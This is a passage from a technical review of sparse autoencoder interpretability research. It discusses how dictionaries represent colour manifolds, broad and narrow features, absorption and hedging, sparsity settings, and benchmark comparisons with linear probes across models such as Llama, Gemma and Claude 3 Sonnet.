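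The proof also uses an idealised encoder that can assign negative activations, which the standard SAE cannot do. With non-negative activations, two features can represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so a full ring around zero requires at least three features.

If an SAE devotes more features than this to a ring, each of them can specialise in part of it. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms, shattering and dilution:

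| Outcome | Number of features for the ring | What happens as the hue changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capture | about the number of dimensions | The same features stay active and change in strength |
| Shattering | many | One feature switches off as the next switches on |
| Dilution | many, with several active at once | Overlapping sets of features replace one another gradually |

Earlier sections treated separate features for red, blue and green as the remains of a split colour feature. Shattering would also produce these features, and in that case the dictionary may never have had a broad colour feature.

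Bhalla and colleagues created artificial data by placing 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in a 128-dimensional space and making each input the sum of points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on this data, varying k, the number of features active on each input. Unrelated shapes shared features when k was low, compact groups of features appeared at intermediate values, and many redundant features covered each shape when k was high. The best k was near 4 by one measure and between 8 and 16 by another. The four shapes in an input have about ten dimensions in total on average, which fits the second result better.

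They then trained five SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, on layer 19 of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. For concepts such as age, temperature and day of the week, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the concept's manifold the group could reconstruct. Averaged across concepts and designs, reconstruction levelled off only when the group had many more features than the manifold had dimensions, so they conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so repeated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

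The design of the SAE also affected where the boundaries between features fell. On days of the week, TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while those with an L1 penalty divided it along straight lines. This agrees with Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that each SAE design builds in assumptions about the shape of concepts, and that these limit what it can detect. A boundary between a red feature and an orange feature could therefore come from the SAE rather than the model.

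### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose dictionaries whose entries are small groups of directions, called blocks. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g, summed over the active blocks g

where D_g holds the directions of block g and z_g is a short list of numbers, which may be negative. In two of their three designs, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest length ‖z_g‖. The third shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero.

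With a block of two directions for hue, red could have z = (1, 0) and green, a third of the way round the ring, z = (−0.50, 0.87). Both vectors have length 1, so the block is equally active for red and green. The length shows that a colour is present and the angle shows which one, so a single dictionary entry acts as both an any-colour feature and a hue dimension. Grey has no hue, so it would lie near the centre of the ring, where the length is close to zero. The block would need a third direction, perhaps for lightness or for the shared offset, to stay active on grey.

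Fel and colleagues derive the sparsity penalty from their model of the data, in which each block is usually off and, when on, has a position uniformly distributed within a ball. The most probable description of an activation vector then minimises the reconstruction error plus a constant times the number of active blocks. The penalty does not depend on the position inside an active block. This suits a ring, because rotating the axes changes a point's coordinates but not its distance from the origin.

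On artificial sums of known shapes, a single block reconstructed between 93% and 97% of the variance of its matching shape, depending on the design, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE and a best achievable figure of 99%. The data followed the assumptions behind the blocks, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold. The scoring may also favour the blocks. If the SAE was scored on a single feature for each shape, that feature could account for at most half the variance of a uniform circle.

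Real activations provide better support. On the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that all three block designs needed fewer bits to describe the activations than dictionaries of single directions did. The concepts found with the block dictionaries typically had two to four dimensions, and they included manifolds for lighting and shadows. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, well-known neurons that detect curves at different angles read from one continuous manifold.

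A block dictionary might represent colour as a single entry, but so far this is more a possibility than a finding. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives a whole colour circle as an example of what could activate as one entry, but only to illustrate how blocks work. The person training the dictionary also has to choose the block size. Reconstruction alone favours large blocks, and a block larger than colour needs could combine colour with something unrelated.

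### Evidence on colour

The most direct evidence from a language model comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 prompts of the form "The hex code … is for the color" (a hex code is a six-digit code for a colour on a screen). They recorded the activations at the last token and plotted them along the directions of greatest variation. The points formed a paraboloid, a bowl-like surface, with hue varying around the circumference and lightness along another dimension.

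Neighbouring colours often have similar codes, so the shape might reflect only the digits in those codes. An intervention makes this less likely. Bhalla and colleagues divided the hues into bins, found the centre of each, and moved one prompt's activation step by step from centre to centre. As they did so, the model's next-word probabilities for "red", "orange", "yellow" and so on changed smoothly, so the model evidently uses these positions when it names a colour.

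The SAE features followed the surface less neatly. Individual features had mixed responses across the range of hues, so few could be named after a single colour. But the directions of three features, selected with the help of labels, spanned a space in which the arrangement of colours was clearly visible. A few features can therefore reveal the manifold even if many more are needed to reconstruct it.

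The experiment cannot show whether the model also has a general colour direction. Every prompt is about a colour, and the plotting method, principal component analysis, first subtracts the average of all the activations, which removes anything the colours all share. One could test for a general direction by comparing each colour prompt with a matched prompt about something else and checking whether the differences share a large component across all hues.

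Peng and colleagues also used hex colour codes, with SAEs trained on text embeddings. A few colour features together traced a manifold, and these features transferred to text and images, which would be surprising if they only recorded patterns of digits. The experiment also shows that a colour manifold can appear in the activations of ordinary SAE features, which Peng and colleagues regard as atoms.

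A third piece of evidence comes from natural scenes and doesn't involve a neural network. In *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*, Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) simulated how the three types of cone cell in the human eye would respond to each pixel of 503 photographs. They rescaled the responses so that they varied equally along their three main axes, and then learned a dictionary for them. The loss was essentially that of a standard SAE with an L1 penalty, but they computed the activations for each pixel by optimisation instead of with an encoder.

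With six entries, the dictionary learned red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. The first four are the unique hues, which people tend not to see as mixtures of other colours. Colours between two neighbouring hues activated both entries, but the entries for opposite hues, such as red and green, were not active together. Belsten and colleagues attribute the result to the statistics of natural scenes, in which strongly saturated colours are more common in some directions of colour space than in others. A sparse dictionary can therefore divide a continuous colour space into a few familiar colours.

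The entries moved as the dictionary grew. With four or five entries, one pointed towards yellow-green. When a sixth was added, a separate green entry appeared and the yellow-green one shifted to yellow. Under the recovery principle, a feature learned by a small dictionary should persist in larger ones, but the yellow-green entry did not. However, the principle's conditions do not hold here, because six directions in a three-dimensional space must be linearly dependent. The study also provides no evidence for or against an any-colour feature, because every pixel has a colour and the dictionary therefore had no colourless examples to learn from.

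### Ordinary features can also form a ring

Activations can form a ring even if the model stores hue as a set of ordinary features. Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are at hue angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and their feature directions have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. A hue between two of them activates both, with strengths given by the cosine and sine of its angle from the first. Orange, at 45°, is then 0.71·red + 0.71·yellow. As the hue goes from 0° to 360°, the activation vector traces a closed curve, although at most two features are active at any point. If green's direction were instead the opposite of red's, and blue's the opposite of yellow's, the curve would be a circle in a plane.

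The curve arises because the strength of yellow rises as that of red falls. This is consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, which does not restrict how strengths vary together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) likewise traces another kind of geometry to correlations in the data. Steering along the ring cannot distinguish the two accounts either, because a gradual change from red to yellow should pass through orange on both.

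Bhalla and colleagues note a related difficulty: two features may be active together because they describe the same manifold, or because two separate concepts often occur in the same text. To separate these cases, they record only whether each feature is on or off and fit an Ising model. The model estimates how strongly each pair of features is coupled after accounting for how often each feature is active and for the influence of all the others. In an SAE for Llama, the method found the colour features as a group without using labels. Clustering features by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, separated colours, days and temperatures less well.

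The couplings can show which features belong together, but they do not distinguish a smooth ring from a few correlated atoms. In shattering, the features for different parts of a ring exclude one another and have negative couplings. Ordinary red and green features would also have negative couplings if they were rarely active together.

A better test would be to find the hue at which each feature is most active. If the model has atoms for red, yellow, green and blue, SAEs that differ only in their random initialization should all have features that peak at those hues, and a wider dictionary should not keep splitting those features into narrower ones. If the ring is smooth and has no special points, the peaks should vary between runs and increase in number as the dictionary grows.

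A smooth ring could still produce stable peaks if some hues are much more common than others, as Belsten and colleagues' results suggest. The test should therefore also change the mix of colours in the training data, for example by adding many texts about teal. If the ring is smooth, the added texts should shift the peaks of the green and blue features. On Peng and colleagues' theory, the dictionary might learn an additional atom, but those peaks should stay where they are.

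Existing comparisons are less specific. Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs for Llama had poorly matched feature directions but very similar coordinates for any given manifold, as expected if each SAE tiled the same shape differently. However, the SAEs also differed in design, which could explain some of the mismatch. Peng and colleagues found that when SAEs were retrained from a new random start, fewer feature directions reappeared in wider dictionaries. This could be because wider dictionaries tile manifolds arbitrarily, or because rarer features are harder to learn.

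## Whether sparsity and width decide if the broad feature appears

According to Dorrell, an optimal dictionary cannot contain both a pure feature for colour and a pure feature for red. Peng and colleagues prove that a wide enough dictionary has a feature for each. Both proofs can be correct because they start from different assumptions and prove different things. Chanin and colleagues make a third set of assumptions in their absorption proof.

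| | Chanin and colleagues | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty | L1 penalty | At most K active features, no penalty |
| Strengths of colour and red | Both always 1 | Any | Vary separately between 0 and 1 |
| Result | Absorption lowers the loss | The pure pair is not a local optimum | Each concept has a feature that is active on nearly the right texts |

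### How a direction can drift while the activations stay right

None of the three papers makes the following comparison, but it follows from their assumptions. Let c and r again be perpendicular directions of length 1, for colour and for what red adds to it, so that a red text has the activation vector pc + qr. The colour feature points along c. Now tilt the red feature towards c by an amount t, so that it points along r + tc. Its column must have length 1, so its activation rises from q to q√(1 + t²). It also supplies tq of the colour direction, which leaves p − tq for the colour feature. The L1 cost of the text is therefore

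(p − tq) + q√(1 + t²)

The cost falls as t grows, because √(1 + t²) grows more slowly than t. But the formula holds only while p − tq is at least zero, since activations cannot be negative. For a text with p = 1 and q = 0.5, the figures are:

| Tilt t | Colour feature | Red feature | L1 cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 |
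| 2 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

Dorrell's result concerns the first row. The pure pair is unstable because a small tilt always lowers the loss. Peng and colleagues prove recovery in activation for parents and children. This kind of recovery requires only that the colour feature stay active, which it does in every row but the last. At t = 0.5, the red feature has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with colour, yet both features are still active on the right texts.

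How far the tilt goes depends on the strengths. If every red text has p = 1 and q = 0.5, the tilt can reach t = 2, where the colour feature no longer activates on any of them (full absorption). If the ratio p/q varies between 0.5 and 4, a dictionary that reconstructs every text exactly can tilt only as far as t = 0.5, where the colour feature fails to activate only on texts with p/q = 0.5.

Independent strengths, spread evenly between 0 and 1, are a harder case because some red texts contain hardly any colour. Any tilt spoils the reconstruction of a few texts. For small t, the average squared error on red texts is about t³/12, and the average saving from an L1 penalty of weight λ is about λt/2. The total loss is lowest at

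t ≈ √(2λ)

With λ = 0.005, t is about 0.1 and the colour feature does not activate on about 5% of red texts. So even an L1 penalty can leave a usable colour feature if the strengths vary enough. The calculation allows only the red feature's direction to change and assumes that training finds the minimum, so real SAEs may do worse.

### What changes when k is fixed

The SAEs of Peng and colleagues have no L1 penalty, so a tilt towards colour doesn't lower the loss as long as k leaves room for both features. With independent strengths, it raises the loss slightly. A tilt of t = 1 gives an average error of 0.042, about 6% of the average squared length of a red text, and a tilt of 0.1 gives about 0.01%. Tilting the red feature away from colour adds no error, by the identity in the opening section. A correct k therefore does much more to preserve the colour feature's activations than to determine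 the red feature's direction.

If the strengths are always equal, a correct k does not prevent absorption from changing the activations. One dictionary can have columns c and r, and another c and (c + r)/√2. Both reconstruct every text exactly, and using fewer features does not lower the loss. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a TopK-type SAE whose k was slightly too low. Raising k to the correct value would remove the advantage of absorption, but absorption would become a disadvantage only if the strengths varied.

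A fixed k also changes the effect of extra width. An L1 penalty shrinks every activation by a small amount, s. Under a test that Dorrell derives, one more feature could lower the loss if any input has a reconstruction error longer than s. Suppose colour and red are both active on a text. The shrinkage leaves an error of s along each of the two perpendicular directions, so the total error has length 1.41s, and a composed feature for colour and red would help. Once that feature alone covers the text, the error has length s, and another feature would not lower the loss on that text. TopK causes no shrinkage, so the colour and red features already reconstruct the text exactly, and a composed feature would not reduce the error.

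This is why the two theories make opposite predictions about very wide dictionaries. Under an L1 penalty, a dictionary would use an additional feature to replace a pair of features with one, whereas with a correct k and no penalty, it would use that feature to represent another concept.

### Choosing k

These arguments assume that k is correct. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines what happens when it is not, and argues that an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. According to Peng and colleagues, the paper finds that learned directions are correlated when k is wrong, and proposes choosing the k that makes them closest to perpendicular.

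If the features for red and blue both tilt towards colour by t, and the underlying directions are perpendicular, the features' cosine similarity is t²/(1 + t²). The fall in similarity between Peng and colleagues' "a" prefix features corresponds to a drop in tilt from about 0.41 at a width of 32,768 to 0.09 at 131,072. The "ab" feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary has a tilt of 0.42. So the tilt apparently changed little between 2,048 and 32,768 features, although k doubled from 32 to 64, and then fell sharply when width quadrupled and k doubled again.

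Choosing k to make all directions perpendicular could also mislead. In the geometry of Park and colleagues, the vectors for "animal" and "mammal" overlap, so choosing k this way would mean trying to remove an overlap that is in the model.

Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Anthropic's 2024 dictionary of 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionary's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge has a direction similar to those of its features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are also in San Francisco. They suggest that the directions are similar because each contains a shared San Francisco direction, which the dictionary did not separate out because the sparsity penalty was too high. They did not test this on Claude, where the similarity could also reflect how the model represents nearby places.

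Their best evidence on k is the control experiment, in which they trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 features with k = 128, the value they had used for their two largest dictionaries. The "a" feature no longer dipped at middle widths, and they conclude that splitting may come mainly from setting k too low.

However, the control skips the width of 2,048, at which the "a" feature in the main series missed most "ab" words, so it would not show a dip confined to widths between 512 and 4,096. The largest Gemini dictionary was also trained for twice as many steps as the others, which may have contributed to its good results. The extra training cannot explain the general trend, because recovery was already high at 65,536 features with the ordinary number of steps.

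Raising k also had a downside. The table compares the Gemini dictionaries with versions trained from a new random start and versions trained at k = 128. A direction persists if it has a match in every larger dictionary of the main series.

| Width and original k | Directions matched after a new start | Directions matched at k = 128 | Persistent, original k | Persistent, k = 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
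| 512, k = 32 | 91.8% | 76.0% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096, k = 32 | 87.0% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768, k = 64 | 54.5% | 50.3% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

In the two smaller dictionaries, changing k altered clearly more directions than a new random start did. Persistence fell at all three widths and in two of the three Nemotron dictionaries. In the third, it rose slightly, from 38.9% to 41.5%. So the setting that kept the broad "a" feature active on its cases produced less stable directions overall.

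Peng and colleagues take this as support for the usual practice of raising k as dictionaries grow. That practice can be reconciled with a theory in which K is a property of the model, because a small dictionary can hold only some of the concepts in a text. If a text contains 100 concepts and 40 of them are common enough to have a feature, a k of 32 is eight too low, and some features will have to combine concepts. A k of 128 is 88 too high, and the 88 extra features will probably be mixtures that approximate the missing concepts. On this reading, each width has its own suitable k, so the two settings have to be judged together.

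### Dictionaries that are too narrow

A dictionary can also have the right sparsity but too little width. Suppose 20% of texts mention a colour other than red, 5% mention red, and all strengths are 1. If the dictionary has a single feature for all of them and no offset, the direction with the smallest squared error is c + 0.24r, scaled to length 1. The feature activates at 0.97 on the other colours and 1.20 on red. It detects colour perfectly, but its direction includes some of the red direction.

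The section on Matryoshka SAEs calls this distortion feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) attributes it to correlated features in narrow SAEs. Hedging adds part of the narrow concept to the broad feature's direction without reducing the broad feature's coverage, whereas absorption puts part of the broad concept into the narrow feature and does reduce that coverage. Widening the dictionary should prevent hedging, since red can then have its own feature, but it also makes absorption possible.

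Dorrell's argument about concepts left in the reconstruction error implies that hedging is unavoidable in an optimal dictionary when the hierarchy is strict. A looser relation between concepts imposes weaker constraints. His example is "yellow", which is strong in daytime and weak otherwise. A daytime feature can leave yellow in the reconstruction error unless the daytime and yellow directions point partly in opposite ways. A heavier L1 penalty also relaxes these constraints, because an optimal dictionary can then leave more of the input unexplained.

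Real narrow dictionaries mix concepts that are far less related than red and colour. Peng and colleagues describe a feature in their Gemini dictionary of 4,096 features that responds to the word "transform", electrical transformers, geometric transformations and the Transformers franchise. The largest dictionary has separate features for these. The mixed feature's direction also includes part of a general "change" feature from the largest dictionary, but many texts that activate the general feature do not activate the mixed one. A narrow dictionary can therefore include a broad concept in its directions but fail to detect it in many texts.

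### When a parent is cheaper than its children

In the results so far, greater sparsity has always made the broad feature less likely to appear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive a condition under which it makes the feature more likely to appear. They consider inputs that contain several children of one parent at once, such as a text that mentions red, blue and green. Each child is the parent's direction plus α times a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. If k children are present (not the k of TopK), the input is k times the parent's direction plus α times the sum of the children's own directions.

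The loss is the squared error plus λ for every active feature. A dictionary with one feature per child reconstructs the input exactly with k features, so its loss is λk. A dictionary with only the parent feature misses all the individual directions, which gives an error of α²k, and pays λ once. The parent alone is cheaper when α²k + λ is below λk, which means

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For three children and α = 0.5, the boundary is at 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. The table adds a third dictionary, with the parent and the three individual directions as separate features. This dictionary also reconstructs the input exactly but needs four active features.

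| Penalty λ | Children only | Parent only | Parent and individual directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 2.00 |

An auditor would want the last dictionary, which keeps the parent and all the individual directions, but it never has the lowest loss when the sparsity penalty is positive. Zhang and colleagues show that keeping the parent and only some of the individual directions never beats both of the simpler options. But these results again depend on the strengths of the parent and the individual directions being locked together. On a text with colour at 0.9 and red at 0.3, a composed feature along (c + r)/√2 leaves a squared error of 0.18. Using separate features for colour and red removes this error but adds one active feature, so it gives a lower loss if λ is below 0.18.

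The boundary also matters little for a text that names a single colour, because with k = 1 the parent alone gives a higher loss than the child, whatever the penalty. For k = 2 and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5, and it falls towards α², or 0.25, as the number of children grows. The effect is therefore more likely to appear in summaries of whole passages than in activations at a single word.

Zhang and colleagues call the switch to the parent "absorption". This is close to the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean by the word, because the switch keeps the broad feature and loses the narrow ones. The difference matters for Matryoshka SAEs, which do well on the usual measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that if the smallest dictionary holds the parent, each individual direction is worth a feature only when the penalty λ is below α². In the example, the narrow features would then drop out at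 a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.375. So a Matryoshka SAE could be better than a standard SAE at keeping the colour feature, but lose the red and blue features at a lower penalty.

### Tests of the boundary

Artificial data are useful here because the experimenter knows which parent and child features the data contain. High scores on real models can be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

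Zhang and colleagues generated inputs for 30 combinations of family size and α. In each, the penalty at which using the parent gave a lower loss on half of the inputs was within about 5% of the predicted value. This confirms that one formula works well when the number of active children varies, but it is limited evidence about SAEs because the test computes the losses of the two dictionaries directly, without using an SAE.

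They also trained TopK SAEs on 16 combinations. In 12, the switch came within one step of the predicted number of active features. The other four were those with 16 children per family, where the dictionaries kept a parent feature alongside features for the children's individual directions. The loss comparison rules out this arrangement, but a TopK SAE has no penalty for each active feature, which may be why it can keep both. These four cases modestly support the view that a parent and its children can coexist when the loss contains no penalty, though the failures in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase* show that training does not always produce this arrangement.

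The prediction failed its first test on a real model. Zhang and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small open language model, with a public TopK SAE of 32,768 features. They took 50 families from the WordNet hierarchy, each with 4 to 10 children, and checked how often words in a family shared the same strongest feature. Families with a low predicted boundary should have shared it more often. The preregistered criterion for success was a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the boundary and the amount of sharing. The correlation was +0.41, and a repeat on the larger Pythia-410m gave +0.49.

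The paper attributes most of this failure to family size, because any one feature is more likely to be the strongest for a word by chance when the family is small. It also uses the number of children in the family in place of the number present in a text, which the theory does not justify. But it concedes that part of the failure may be real, because the results also changed with dictionary width when they should not have.

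They then developed a different measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the parent with how well they match the children. On the original families, its correlation with the predicted boundary was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11, after correcting for family size. They then applied the same method, unchanged, to new families, where the correlations were −0.605 (75 families) and −0.914 (41 families). Groups of randomly chosen siblings almost never gave such strong correlations.

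The new families make it unlikely that the correlation is due to chance, but its meaning is less clear. The method estimates both the boundary and the family directions from the model's activations, so some of the correlation may come from the geometry of the word families rather than from which features the SAE learned. The method also estimates the parent's direction differently at the two layers, and the layer-6 approach did no better than random siblings at layer 11. The SAE has a fixed number of active features, whereas the theory is about a sparsity penalty.

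Zhang and colleagues reject feature hedging as an explanation because the features' encoder and decoder directions are closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94, but this does not exclude hedging of the kind in the example above. They describe hedging as a mismatch between the two directions. The hedged colour feature in the example has the same encoder and decoder direction, so its similarity would be exactly 1, even though that direction is partly red.

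Adding a family's parent direction at layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523, and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount. Random directions had almost no effect. The model evidently uses this part of the activation space, but the interventions did not separate the parent from its children within it, so they also leave open whether the parent has its own feature.

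### Whether any level of detail is the right one

If the settings decide which features appear, there may be no dictionary that has found the model's own units. Leask and colleagues support this doubt by breaking a dictionary's features into smaller parts that several features share. A feature that looks basic in a dictionary of one size may turn out to be a combination of such parts.

For colour, such a decomposition could recover a broad concept that seems to be missing from the dictionary but is spread across its narrower features. Suppose a dictionary has eight features, each pointing along the sum of a colour direction and a different hue direction, and that the colour direction and the eight hue directions are all perpendicular. None of the eight features represents colour alone. If we train a second, single-entry dictionary on these eight features, the best direction for its entry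 has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with colour, because colour is the only part that all eight share. In practice, the shared part could be something else that colour words have in common, such as being adjectives, so it would need testing like any other feature.

Peng and colleagues would instead call the eight features molecules and the feature found by the second dictionary an atom. They predict that with enough width and a suitable k, the features should have no shared parts left. The near-zero similarity between the "a" prefixes in their largest dictionary fits this prediction, but it covers only one family of spellings. Training a second SAE on all 131,072 columns would be a more general test. If it found many interpretable shared parts, the largest dictionary would still consist of molecules.

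Comparing models provides another kind of evidence for common units. Peng and colleagues matched features between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by the texts that activate them. About 11,000 features, or 8%, had a partner at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000, or 21%, at 0.5. The shared features include trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. Two unrelated sets of units would be unlikely to share so many specific topics. But both dictionaries were trained on nearly the same texts, and most features had no partner even at 0.5.

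Peng and colleagues also draw a comparison with human vocabularies. Linguists compare languages using Swadesh lists, which contain concepts that nearly every language has a word for. The paper's examples include "red" and "green" but not "colour". Peng and colleagues see such overlap between languages as a hint that limited vocabularies tend towards the same concepts. But the overlap may equally reflect what people need to talk about, which a model trained on human text would inherit.

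## How well single features match broad and narrow concepts in tests

Researchers can test a trained dictionary by checking whether it has a feature for a concept whose cases are already known, such as Italy or living rooms. They have compared how well the best single feature, a small set of features, and a linear probe on the raw activations detect such concepts. If the probe does well and the best feature does badly, the model has the information but no single feature matches the concept. If a small set of features then comes close to the probe, the concept has probably split across several features, as the letter L did.

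### Narrow concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

An early large test covered only narrow concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, using an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. To find out whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features most active on its last token. Claude wrote a description of each feature, and a human rater judged whether the description singled out the concept or some part of it. A description that mentioned physicists, especially Feynman, was just barely specific enough to count, but one that mentioned physicists such as Feynman was not.

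Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To see how coverage depends on frequency, they took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAEs' training data. In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was slightly less than one mention per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have roughly that chance.

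Colour words are far more common than this, but that does not guarantee a colour feature, because the test used only concepts that a single unambiguous word names. A search for the word "colour" would miss most mentions of colours, so it is unclear which frequency the rule should use for a broad concept. The rater also accepted a feature for part of a concept, so a feature for red could count as a colour feature. Finally, the procedure checked whether a feature was active on a prompt, but not on the concept's other cases.

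These gaps matter because the same dictionaries showed feature splitting. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the next and eleven fine-grained features in the largest. The coverage test does not measure whether any of the eleven is active on mentions of the city in general.

### Features against probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested detection directly, using 113 sets of texts, each with a yes-or-no question to answer. Some questions are narrow, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room" or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others are broad, such as whether a tweet is happy. Their main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

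For each question, they recorded the activations at the last token of every text and ran them through the SAE. They picked the k features (k = 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts, and trained a logistic regression on those features alone. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to a small neural network. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

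Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the method with the best validation score for each question and recording its score on separate test texts. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE classifiers added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 questions, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding the SAE classifiers also did not help on average with small training sets or rare answers. When many training labels were wrong, the SAE classifiers did worse in a direct comparison with logistic regression on the raw activations.

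Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers using SAE features at the last token beat the baselines on only 2.2% of the datasets. The figure rose to 19.6% when the classifiers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could use every token too, so much of the apparent gain came from the extra tokens rather than the SAE.

Dictionary width made little difference to these classifiers, but a higher L0 and a larger k both helped. The L0 result fits the argument that overly strict sparsity damages features, though a higher L0 also gives the classifier more active features to choose from.

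A single feature was enough to detect some narrow concepts. The best feature for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99, and the best one for Italy had 0.989. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that detecting whether a historical figure was a politician takes eight features. This suggests that broader concepts may need more features, but "politician" differs from "living room" in more than breadth, since detecting it depends on knowledge about a person rather than on the words in the text.

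A high AUC is also a weaker result than a high F1. Suppose a feature is active on every text about living rooms and on 2% of all other texts. Its AUC is 0.99. Its precision is 0.98 if half of the texts are about living rooms, but if only 1% are, its precision is 0.34 and its F1 is 0.50. A feature can also have a high AUC because it is active when the concept is absent. The best feature for classifying whether a historical figure was male responds to references to women.

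In their geometric study of concepts as sets of inputs, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on images. They trained SAEs on embeddings from the image model DINOv3, using photographs from Imagenette, a dataset of ten classes that include chain saws and tench (a fish). They then scored combinations of features, counting an image as a match only if every feature in the combination was active. A supervised linear classifier on the embeddings reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations reached 0.897 for TopK SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs.

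Zhang and colleagues warn that the supervision was not matched, because the classifier could fit its weights to the labels, whereas the labels only helped to choose among existing SAE features. Both methods' scores are also inflated, and the two biases push the comparison in opposite directions. The classifier's F1 comes from the images it was fitted to, and the SAE scores are the best from a sweep over many dictionaries.

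The rule for combining features also affects the results, particularly for a broad concept. Requiring every feature to be active can remove false positives but can't recover missed cases. If a dictionary has separate features for red, blue and green, this rule finds only inputs that contain all three colours, while a logistic regression on the same features could detect any one of them. The gap between 0.897 and 0.998 may therefore overstate how much information the features have lost.

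A single feature was often the best choice under this rule. Zhang and colleagues also tested the five possible star ratings of Yelp reviews, and a single TopK feature scored best for 12 of the 15 concepts. One such feature had an F1 of 0.98 for tench. When they trained SAEs without any tench photographs, the best TopK combination still reached an F1 of 0.80. The best ReLU combination reached 0.74, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.61. Features learned without examples of a concept can thus be right in most of the cases they flag and still miss more than a third of the concept's actual cases.

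### Both levels in the same dictionary

None of the image classes in that comparison contains another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* did test broad concepts together with the narrower ones they contain, and Peng and colleagues found the best average recovery in their largest dictionaries, but those SAEs were trained on text embeddings. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) got a less favourable result in an older test on a language model. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, they used RAVEL, the attribute test from the opening section, to check whether separate sets of features control which country and which continent the model assigns to a city.

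"Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small" tests whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have separate sets of features for the country and the continent a city is in. For each of four public SAEs, the researchers learned which features to replace in order to change the country without changing the continent, or the reverse. They compared the SAEs with the model's own neurons and with distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions for each concept. The SAEs struggled to match the neurons, and none came close to the supervised directions.

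Composed features could produce this result. If the feature for France also contains part of the direction for Europe, replacing it will also disturb the representation of the continent. But errors in the SAE's reconstruction could have a similar effect. The task is also awkward for a hierarchy, because moving Paris to Japan while keeping it in Europe requires a combination that no real city has. The test also allows whole sets of features, so even a good score would not have shown that Europe has its own feature.

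Zhang and colleagues tested both broad and narrow concepts in Gemma-2-2B, using 36 SAEs from SAEBench and about 169,000 tokens of English letters. They started with the first letter of each token. For each letter, they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with it. This feature also had a precision of at least 70% in only 5% of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 instead did not raise the proportion. A linear probe on the raw activations identified the first letter with an accuracy of 0.958.

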